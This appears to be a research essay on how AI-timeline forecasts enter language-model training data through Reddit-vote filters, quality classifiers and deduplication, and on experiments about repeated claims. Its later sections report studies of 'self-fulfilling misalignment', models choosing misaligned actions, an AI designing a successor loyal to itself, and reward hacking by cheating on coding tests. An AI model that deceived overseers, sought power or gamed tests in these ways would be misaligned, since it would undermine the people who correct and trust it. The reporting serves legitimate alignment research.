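Quoting LEAP's "20% by 2030" without the question's acceptance rule makes the panel sound somewhat more doubtful about AI than it was. The rule requires the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof therefore has to appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. Acceptance can take longer, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, which took seven years. Some panelists may have thought that AI would probably succeed but that the institute would not accept the solution in time.

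Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, knew the rule and still gave 40% for 2030. A public statement by Hassabis influenced him most. In early 2025, Hassabis had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis's date, about the middle of 2026, was only a few months early, although other companies solved one first. Mayland suspected that some panelists had never seen the statement. If so, wider repetition of a company leader's bold forecast would have made the panel more accurate.

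A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the Clay Institute accepts a solution in time, the scores for 2030 will be:

- 20% forecast: (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64
- 40% forecast: (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36
- 90% forecast: (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01

A forecast of 90% would have been extreme in 2025, when three quarters of the experts gave 50% or less, but it would have had the best score of the three. A forecast's distance from the median is therefore not a measure of its error. The 20% may still have been reasonable, because things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Dismissals fared worse. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and that the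 AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Representative or accurate

Nobody has measured the median date that forecasts on the web gave, at the start of 2025, for AI to solve a problem of this kind, but suppose it was 2030. That would have been 24 years earlier than the researchers' median of 2054, which would count as severe bias in this comparison. Yet it would have been four years later than the actual date. Rebalancing the web forecasts to match the researchers' median would have increased their error from four years to 28.

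The same correction toward the experts' median would have helped with Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. The 2023 ESPAI gave machines that outperform people at every task only a 10% chance by 2027, so a reader who relied on it would have been right to doubt him. The correction makes a record more accurate only when the experts are closer to the truth than the record is, and in the past two years that has depended on the question. Nobody can tell yet whether the experts are closer on AGI. Most of the dates that company leaders gave in 2025 fall before 2030, so people can check them soon, but the LEAP panel's 2050 will stay untested for more than two decades unless AGI arrives early.

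## What dataset documentation shows about popularity as a filter

When developers choose web pages for a training corpus by popularity, they give a further advantage to the most-shared forecasts, which already have extra copies. The clearest documented cases involve Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts and comments up or down.

### Three uses of Reddit votes

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on WebText, a corpus of web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al.) describes this score as a sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The rule produced 45 million links, all from before 2018, and slightly over 8 million documents after cleaning.

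Other developers then built open copies of WebText. One of these, OpenWebText2, is part of *The Pile* (2021), a large public corpus. OpenWebText2 covers links up to April 2020 and adds up the scores of all posts that link to the same page. Developers also used Reddit-linked pages to train filters for the rest of the web. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists two such filters. The GPT-3 (2020) filter used Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text, and the Pile filter used only Reddit-linked pages.

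Votes had a more direct role in Dolma, an English corpus of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) took about 3% of the text from Reddit itself, dropping comments that had fewer than 3 votes or were shorter than 500 characters. The length rule would exclude "AGI by 2027, mark my words" however many people upvoted it. After testing several formats on small models, they stored every post and comment as a separate document. If a reply points out that the expert in a clip had said "10%", the model trains on that correction separately from the clip's caption.

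In the third case, people voted on different text from the text being filtered. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 ordinary web pages. About half of the good examples came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each of these paired a question with its top-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least 5. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with responses. The researchers scored every page in a filtered web crawl with this classifier and kept the top 10%.

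### Popular pages and pages that read like them

WebText includes a page because people voted for a link to it, whereas DataComp-LM includes a page because its words and pairs of adjacent words resemble those in the reference set, even if nobody has read it. Suppose a widely shared article lists "ten experts who say AGI by 2027" in fragments, while an unread blog post explains in detail why a survey's median was 2047. WebText's rule favours the article, but DataComp-LM's may well favour the blog post.

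A filter based on resemblance therefore favors viral forecasts only if their style is close to the reference text. It might be close, since top-voted answers to simple questions may contain fewer hedges than an expert's full reply. However, the classifier pools all the words on a page, so changing "2060" to "2027" should barely affect a long article's score. Li and colleagues released their tools, so researchers could easily check this by scoring pairs of pages that differ only in a date or a hedge.

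There is good evidence that style alone can decide whether a page passes a related kind of filter, one that rates educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They then scored both versions with three such filters on a scale from 0 to 5. The average score rose in every filter, for example from 1.19 to 1.49 in the one for the FineWeb-Edu corpus. With a pass mark of 3, the filters admitted between 5% and just over 7% of rewritten pages whose originals had scored 2 or less. These filters were trained on a language model's ratings, not on Reddit votes, but the result suggests that a tidy article about an interview clip could pass where a rambling transcript that includes the expert's hedge would fail.

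Li and colleagues also tested popularity directly. They used PageRank, which scores a website by the links that lead to it, to divide their pages into five groups, from least to most linked. Models trained on any one group did worse than a model trained on a random sample of all five, so they had no reason to filter by PageRank. Common Crawl's crawler had already favoured well-linked addresses, so the test shows only that selecting for links a second time did not help.

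### Whose pages the filters remove

Lucy and colleagues studied whether filters favour some people's writing over others'. They matched 10.3 million websites with the "about" pages where their creators describe themselves, and ran a page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for identifying English text.

The filter trained on Reddit-linked pages scored pages from some occupations much higher than others. Keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of all pages retained 35% of data scientists' pages, 34% of software engineers' and 32% of news correspondents'. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% removed about a quarter of estate agents' pages. Pages by people who build AI or write about it for a living are therefore more likely than most to pass this filter. But this may not change the median date, because industry employees in the LEAP survey gave much the same forecasts as economists.

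Language filters could have the opposite effect. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English-language website associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. In ESPAI, researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those who had studied in North America, so this filter might remove more forecasts of early arrival than of late arrival.

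The filters also kept a larger share of individuals' websites than of organisations'. A set of simple rules on length, repetition and symbols removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. The difference is small, but it is some evidence against the idea that filtering favours corporate announcements over personal blogs. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters separately, whereas developers apply several in a row, and the ten did not include DataComp-LM's filter.

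### Why the votes may matter less than they seem to

A Reddit score of 3 is far from viral, because Reddit counts the author's own vote and a post needs only two more upvotes than downvotes from everyone else. WebText also includes each page only once, whether its link earned 3 karma or 30,000.

Even so, a low threshold can remove a lot of text. According to *Talking to the crowd* (2015), slightly more than half of Reddit comments had exactly one point and another 5% had less, so Dolma's rule would have excluded most comments. OpenWebText2's threshold, together with the removal of near-copies, cut that corpus from 69.5 million pages to 17.1 million. If 90% of the links to extreme forecasts reached 3 karma but only 50% of the links to moderate ones did, the filter would multiply the ratio of extreme to moderate forecasts by 1.8. OpenWebText2 also adds up scores across posts, so a page can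 qualify by being posted three times with one point each.

Votes may also favour calmer text. Soldaini and colleagues dropped low-scoring comments partly because they expected such comments to lead to more emotionally charged discussion. They cite earlier research for this expectation and did not test it on forecasts. Reddit users can vote down comments they dislike, whereas an angry reply on Twitter counts in a post's favour. A low score can also mean that readers disagreed with a comment, as members of a forum for AI enthusiasts might disagree with a forecast of "never".

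Most of these votes are also too old to have favoured recent forecasts. Nobody could have upvoted a link to *AI 2027* before 2018.

### Which open corpora still use votes

The newest open corpora select text more by its resemblance to chosen examples than by votes. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, took its web pages from DataComp-LM's filtered corpus. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the parts of Dolma that OLMo 2 reused, and Reddit is not among them. Reddit is also not a source for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

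The quality filter for Dolma 3 was still trained on r/ExplainLikeImFive and OpenHermes 2.5, along with two collections of chatbot conversations. *Olmo 3* explains that the developers used the filter's scores to sort each topic's pages into 20 quality bands, then repeated some of the higher-scoring pages. A page that reads like a top-voted answer may therefore appear several times in the training text.

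Other developers inherit these choices. *MobileLLM-R2* (November 2026) describes a model for phones and similar devices that was trained on web pages from Dolma 3, DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu, as already filtered by those datasets' developers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DataComp-LM's filter as widely used and reports that it discards so much text about code that models trained on the remainder were worse at programming. The filter could also discard tables of survey results, since they don't read much like answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive either.

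### How a quotation survives deduplication

Deduplication should reduce the over-representation of popular text, because the most-shared text has the most copies. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates from the web pages they collected in three steps. They first deleted exact copies, which reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They then deleted near-copies, such as the same article with a different header, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (about 500 characters in English) from the remaining documents, keeping at least one occurrence of each.

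The first two steps compare whole documents, so they don't affect a quotation that appears in fifty different articles. Near-copy detection usually measures how many short word sequences two documents share:

Similarity = sequences in both documents / distinct sequences in either

Suppose two 800-word articles share only a 20-word quotation. Each article contains 796 five-word sequences, 16 of them in the quotation, so the similarity is 16 / (796 + 796 − 16), or about 1%.

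Comparing every pair of documents in full would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It gives each document a set of numerical fingerprints, and the chance that a given fingerprint is the same for two documents equals their similarity, s. In *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, the fingerprints come in 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as a match if all eight agree in at least one group:

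Chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance is more than 99.9% for a reprint that is 90% similar to the original, and less than one in a trillion for the two articles that share only a quotation, so both of those articles stay in the dataset.

Deleting repeated passages could remove the quotation, but only if it is long enough. Hubinger's sentence about a risk of more than 10% within the next decade has about 50 characters, a tenth of the minimum length for removal in Olmo 3's data. It would stay in all fifty articles unless it appeared between two longer passages that were also repeated, as it might in reprints of a news agency's report.

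Dolma instead deletes any paragraph that exactly matches an earlier one, with no 500-byte minimum. If fifty websites print the quotation as an identical standalone paragraph, this rule removes 49 copies but leaves the commentary around them. All fifty copies remain if each site works the quotation into one of its own sentences.

Removing near-copies can also preserve the wrong version of a text. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-copies. The uncorrected first edition of the LEAP paper is still online, so a future corpus that used this rule would keep that edition if the crawler had saved it last.

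### The ten forecasts after deduplication

Olmo 3's three steps kept a quarter of the documents. The table applies the same cut to Record A, the invented record of ten experts' forecasts, rounding up so that each forecast keeps at least one copy. The last row shows the result if only one copy of each forecast remained.

| Forecast | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 | 2042 | 2047 | 2055 | 2070 | Never | Total | Median |
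|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 40 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 85 | 2029 |
| A quarter kept | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 2029 |
| One copy each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2040 |

Cutting the copies to a quarter leaves 25, and the median is still 2029. The share of copies with a forecast of "2027" or "never" falls only from 71% to 60%. With one copy of each forecast, that share is 20% and the median returns to 2040, the same as the experts'. Deduplication corrects the over-representation only if it removes a larger proportion of the most-copied forecasts than of the others, which is less likely when the copies are paraphrases.

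Newer methods compare meaning as well as wording. For *MobileLLM-R2*, the developers turned each document into a list of numbers representing its content and removed documents whose lists were very similar. This might catch some articles that paraphrase each other. Li and colleagues tried a version of the technique and found it made their models slightly worse, which may discourage other developers from using it.

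Some developers restore the repetition after removing duplicates. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes pipelines that keep one copy of each document and then repeat it according to its original number of copies. Others deduplicate only partly, as DataComp-LM does. *FineWeb2* records the size of each group of near-copies so that its developers can decide later which documents to repeat. If developers restored every copy in the example, Record A's median would return to 2029.

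The reason for restoring copies is that people tend to copy good text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that often-duplicated documents in DataComp-LM's corpus were probably higher quality, but that keeping many of the duplicates hurt performance. *LLM360 K2* (2025) points out that only some reasons for duplication relate to quality. An AI forecast that people copied because it was alarming would get the same boost as a good encyclopaedia article.

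### Crawl dates, papers and transcripts

The date of a crawl can matter more than any filter. Li and colleagues used only pages that Common Crawl had saved by the end of 2022, partly to avoid text written by language models. Their corpus therefore contains neither the 2023 ESPAI results nor anything company leaders have said about AI since then. Olmo 3's web pages extend to the end of 2024, which is too early to include LEAP or Coxon's posts.

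Developers can also run their own crawls. For Olmo 3, its developers started a crawler from academic websites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDF files without bypassing paywalls. After filtering, academic documents made up 13.6% of the training mix. Survey papers, including their medians and ranges, therefore have a route into the corpus that doesn't depend on Reddit votes, while video clips have no equivalent route.

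Transcripts enter a corpus mainly because developers collect them deliberately, as for the Common Pile, or because they are on a crawled web page, like the transcript Patel published with his interview. Olmo 3's pretraining sources include no deliberate collection of transcripts. Captions that appear only inside a video player are usually missing from a crawl because developers extract text from the page's own code.

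A transcript on a web page has to pass the same filters as other web text. Dolma's rules delete paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, which could remove raw automatic captions. The three filters that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested can process only 512 tokens at a time, or less than three minutes of speech. If developers score only the start of each document, the host's introduction could determine whether a two-hour interview stays in the corpus.

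### What the leading laboratories do not disclose

Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. OpenAI used Reddit votes to help select training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but there is no public record of whether it still does.

Even companies that let people download their models reveal little about how they pretrained them. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 such releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. The median release met six. None of the 27 releases that came without substantial access to training data and code adequately described which kinds of websites the text came from. Disclosure has also declined in some families of models. Meta listed the sources of Llama 1's training data and the share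 of each, but later Llama reports have no equivalent list. DeepSeek's score fell from six to three over successive releases.

For the strongest closed models, outsiders therefore don't know which sites the developers crawl or license, how many interview transcripts they include, what their filters treat as good text, or how often they repeat a document. Depending on that repetition, a model could train on something like the 85 copies in Record A or the ten that remain when each forecast counts once.

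## Training experiments on repeated claims and on writing about AI

The difference between 85 copies and ten matters only if repetition changes what a model learns. Nobody appears to have tested this with forecasts, but several teams have trained models on contradictory facts, survey opinions and stories about AI.

### When documents disagree

A corpus may contain conflicting forecasts of the same event, such as "by 2030" and "around 2047". Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied how models resolve such conflicts. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two sets of details, with different birth dates, universities and employers. For each person, five short biographies in one style contained the first set, and five in another style contained the second. The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on all the biographies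 and measured how often it gave one version a higher probability than the other.

If style made no difference, each version would win about 50% of the time. The newspaper version beat the social media version 60.7% of the time and the novel version 63.9% of the time. Correctly spelled text beat misspelled text 59.5% of the time. Newspaper style still beat novel style when the researchers worded the test statements like a novel, so the model was not simply favoring the style that matched the test statements.

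Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper, and added other biographies that mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. After training, the model also favoured that group's account of people whom the added biographies didn't cover.

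These results suggest that formal reports of a survey's 2047 forecast would have a modest advantage over an equal number of social media posts repeating a clip's "by 2030", but that newspaper articles about the clip would cancel this advantage. The tests of style used equal numbers of biographies, so they don't show whether a claim that appears twice in a formal style could outweigh one that appears 50 times in an informal style. Repetition might also have an indirect effect. If most pages about AI give early dates, a model might come to favour other claims about AI from sites that agree with the majority.

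When a chatbot searches the web, the same conflict arises in its prompt, without any new training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models with conflicting claims in their prompts. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

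### Errors that agree with each other

A model might discount careless claims on its own if they fit badly with the rest of its training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem.

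Researchers usually score such a test by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, which can be misleading. Suppose half the documents give the correct answer and the other half are divided equally among five wrong ones. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. The correct answer wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for correct answers as such. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

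Share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong answer)]

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50% on this measure. With random errors, models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller ones did not prefer the correct answer. With the consistent false rules, no model preferred the correct answer, and scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. These scores were closer to 50% when all the answers were equally long.

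The usual pairwise score for the 86-million-parameter models with random errors was 87.4%, which makes the preference look about four times as large. The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on pairwise scores. When the number of false rules went from one to two, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at about 48%, so he withdrew the conclusion he had drawn from that increase.

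In an exception to the result for consistent errors, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution did slightly worse than the correct answer. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The experiments also concern mathematics, where a model can learn a rule that produces the right answer, whereas no such rule exists for the date of human-level AI.

Still, fifty articles with the same "2030" are more like a consistent error than a random one, because journalists who misremembered the date independently would give many different years. If they all copied one misleading clip, Krestnikov's results give little reason to expect a model to discount the error.

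The same arithmetic applies to moderate forecasts, because they are spread over many dates. In the invented Record A, 2027 accounts for 47% of the copies, "never" for 24% and every other forecast for 12% or less. If a model reproduces these frequencies and always outputs its most probable answer, that answer will be 2027, even though the median of the copies is 2029 and the experts' median is 2040. The most probable answer is also very sensitive to small differences in copying. If each of the ten forecasts has one copy, they tie at 10% each, and one extra copy of any forecast makes it the most probable answer, at 18%. A real model would probably treat nearby dates as related, so "2038", "around 2040" and "the early 2040s" would support each other and reduce this effect.

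### How much repetition it takes

Further training can teach a model a wrong answer to a question it previously answered correctly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, wrote true and false versions of 52 facts, such as the capital of France, as news, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and other kinds of text. They then continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer afterwards.

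| Share of the texts that were false | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and about 64% at most |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which is wrong for the lower end.

Usually, 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous. Assuming 30% were, about 10% of the clear answers were false when 10% of the texts were false, and about 43% were false when half of the texts were. The share of false answers among the models' clear answers therefore roughly followed the share of false texts.

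More conflict in the training text barely changed the share of ambiguous answers, so it did not make the models more hesitant. Their answers also tended to stay the same for long periods and then switch suddenly. If forecasts work the same way, a model trained on more and more copies of "2030" might keep answering 2047 and then switch to 2030, rather than moving gradually through 2040 and 2035. It might express the same confidence before and after the switch.

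Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied whether a model that learns a claim from many documents merely repeats it or also uses it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. The trained models used the claims in code and in estimates of related quantities, and usually defended them through a four-turn debate with another model. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were easier to dislodge.

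The false claims most similar to forecasts were about events after the model's original training data ended, so that data could not contradict them. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that would separate false claims from true ones, but failed for all claims of this kind. A corpus from 2026 likewise can't show whether AI will do most jobs by 2030, though it can contain conflicting forecasts.

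Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents changed the model's answers to related questions more than paraphrases of a single description did. Fifty articles that each discuss a forecast differently may therefore have more effect than fifty reworded summaries of it. Deduplication is also less likely to remove the articles than the summaries.

In both experiments, the texts being tested made up a much larger share of the training data than they would in a web crawl. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, every training text concerned one of the 52 facts. The best evidence on more realistic shares comes from studies of memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus, so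 models trained on the smaller corpus memorised a text with one copy more strongly. Models could also forget text that appeared early in training and was not repeated later.

In another pretraining experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025, *Train Once, Answer All*) inserted benchmark questions with their answers into the training data. Four copies raised a model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies, 36 times as many, raised it by 19 points. If forecasts follow the same pattern, four copies of a forecast will hardly affect a model and 144 will have a noticeable effect, but the effect will grow more slowly than the number of copies.

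There is also correlational evidence from unaltered text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' judgments of which of two people or things is more popular with how often each appears in the open OLMo corpus. It reports that the judgments matched these counts more closely than they matched popularity on Wikipedia. The researchers have not yet extended the analysis to claims.

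### Opinions and attributed views

At most one of the two answers was correct in each of these conflicts, and researchers usually knew which one. An expert who forecasts 2030 also disagrees with one who forecasts 2047, but neither forecast has been proven wrong yet. The best answer may be that experts' dates vary widely, which would have counted as ambiguous under Churina and colleagues' scoring.

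The closest test with no false answers used political and social opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans. They made 11 sets of training examples in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on each set, and scored the models' answers as follows:

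Agreement with group 1 = answers that match group 1 / answers that match either group

If a model reproduces the mixture, this score equals group 1's share of the examples. But on questions that the training had covered with different wording, the models favored the majority group more than its share of the examples would predict. Their answers also moved toward the majority group on questions that the training had not covered, but by a smaller amount.

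The exaggeration was large when training ended with example answers or with pairs of better and worse answers. It was smaller when training ended with reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of the model's own attempts. When the models reasoned before answering, the proportions in their answers were close to those in the training examples.

In this experiment, a small majority among the example answers could become a larger one in the model's own answers. If 60% of the example answers about AI favoured early dates, a model that answered immediately might favour them more than 60% of the time. But Liu and colleagues used post-training to teach the models to choose among numbered options, whereas a pretraining corpus contains articles. Nobody knows whether a majority among articles has the same effect.

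Articles also usually attribute a forecast to somebody. A model could learn that Amodei expected very capable AI by 2026 or 2027 without giving that date as its own answer. An experiment on an unrelated subject suggests that attribution only partly keeps a model from adopting a claim. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with a particular belief, such as that they are incapable. They then gave the models new situations and asked them to choose among six replies, each reflecting a different belief.

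When the reactions were Llama-3.1-8B's own replies, training raised the share of choices that fitted the belief by 22.0 percentage points. When the same sentences began with "Sam thought", which attributed them to somebody else, the increase was 16.5 points, about three quarters as large. When they were examples on a therapy worksheet, it was 11.2 points. Two other models gave similar results. Mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect, so it should also be weaker in a real corpus, which quotes many experts who disagree.

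### Four models with different text about AI

Text about AI could also affect a model because the model is itself an AI. If most of the AI systems in its training text deceive people or seek power, a model that has to continue a text as "an AI assistant" might predict that the assistant will do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this "self-fulfilling misalignment". (A misaligned system is one that acts against its developers' or users' intentions.)

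The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens from DataComp-LM's corpus and then on another 50 billion in midtraining. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The researchers tested them on 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcast transcripts and a textbook about AI safety. One question is based on a passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI designs a successor that will be loyal to it.

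| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% invented text about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% invented text about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The researchers removed text about AI using lists of terms that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. AI forecasts probably made up only a small part of the flagged text, because the lists covered general discussion of AI and hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The researchers replaced what they removed with more of the remaining text, so all the corpora had at least 500 billion tokens.

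Only the comparison between the first two rows concerns text that people actually published. Removing that text lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. But the filter removed both calm and alarming text, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The filtered model was also trained on little text about how AI systems behave in any situation.

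The added positive text lowered the rate by more than 30 points on both the article questions and the textbook questions. The added negative text had a smaller and less consistent effect. It raised the rate by six points on the article questions, for which the researchers had generated an average of about 2,780 matching negative documents each, and made no difference on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

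Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model with added negative text made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. This reversed the earlier result, possibly because a model that has seen more bad behaviour can more easily learn to avoid it. The positive text still helped. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. In some other versions of the experiment, in which the researchers added the negative text only late in training, the harmful effect persisted after post-training.

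Each of the four models was trained once, using about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. The error estimates account only for differences in how the questions were worded, not for differences between training runs on the same text. This matters little for a fall from 45% to 9%, but a rise from 45% to 51% could be partly chance.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's researchers tried the same invented documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. They trained one copy on documents about aligned AIs, one on documents about misaligned AIs, and one on neither (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). The table shows how the two designs differ.

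| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New models of 6.9 billion parameters | A pretrained model the size of o4-mini |
| When the documents came | Throughout pretraining and midtraining, in the main experiment | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Amount added | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Version with AI text removed | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Conversations and preferences, including safety examples | Reasoning, mathematics and coding, without safety training |
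| Tests | Choices between two actions | The same choices, plus conversations and tasks for agents |

On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the model trained on positive documents made the most aligned choices and the one trained on negative documents made the fewest, as expected, although the differences were smaller. In the conversation tests, these two models usually behaved similarly, and both usually behaved better than the model trained without either set of documents. On one conversation test, the model trained on negative documents behaved better than the one trained on positive documents. In the tests with agents, which included coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

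The timing of the documents probably doesn't explain the different conclusions, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added about 500 million tokens of positive text in midtraining only. The two studies agree fairly well where their tests overlap. The effect fades in tests that look less like the training documents, and Tice and colleagues ran few of those because their small models could not carry out long tasks. OpenAI's reasoning training may also have weakened the effect. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment at all, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly, might help a model learn good behaviour later.

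### What a model says and what it does

Neither study measured the models' forecasts of when AI will be able to do most jobs or how likely it is to cause a disaster. Training could change how a model behaves without changing its forecasts. For example, a model could learn from science fiction to deceive people and still predict that human-level AI will arrive in 2060. The rise in misaligned choices from 31% to 45% is therefore not evidence that text about AI makes models' forecasts earlier.

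Other experiments show how far a model's statements can differ from its actions. In Baines, Bostock and colleagues' (2026) *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, models chose ships for imaginary trade routes. The researchers trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when that costs more. They then gave it 8,192 examples of choices in which the charter and the cheapest option pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Another version, for which 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheapest ship over the charter, followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often.

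Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or passing a test by exploiting its flaws, as acceptable and useful to developers. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to cheat on coding tests without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without being trained on the documents.

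In both studies, documents changed what the model said more reliably than what it did. This suggests that repeated forecasts could change the forecasts a model states, even if the effects on its behaviour fade. But developers can also directly train how a model answers questions about AI's future. If 164 examples can change how a model picks ships, training on a few hundred cautious answers about AI timelines might be enough to make it say "experts disagree" instead of giving a date it learned in pretraining.

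### An experiment that varies only the copies

To learn whether repetition changes a model's forecasts, researchers would have to train models on the same forecasts while varying the number of copies. The table shows three possible versions, each with the ten forecasts from Record A and 850 articles.

| Forecast | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 | 2042 | 2047 | 2055 | 2070 | Never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
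| Equal | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 2040 |
| Mostly early | 400 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 2029 |
| Mostly late | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 2070 |

The same ten experts give the same ten dates in every version. A model that in effect counts each expert once should answer about 2040 in all three. One that reproduces the median of the copies should answer 2040, 2029 and 2070. One that repeats the forecast it has seen most often should answer 2027 in the second version and 2070 in the third. The third version is needed because a model might give early dates for another reason, such as enthusiasm about technology elsewhere in the corpus. If the number of copies matters, the third version should make the answer later.

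Every copy should be a separately written article that could survive deduplication. The articles should have the same mix of lengths and styles for every date, because Li and colleagues found that style matters. Researchers should also randomly assign the experts' names and arguments to dates. Otherwise the expert who says 2027 might have the most persuasive argument, and the effect of persuasion would look like an effect of repetition.

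An experiment on AI forecasts could use most of the method in *Hubble*. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to have 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, and trained matching models without the added texts. To keep the number of copies accurate, they also searched the original corpus for the same texts and removed 7,540 documents. This step would be much harder for AI forecasts, because an ordinary corpus already contains an unknown number of them in many wordings.

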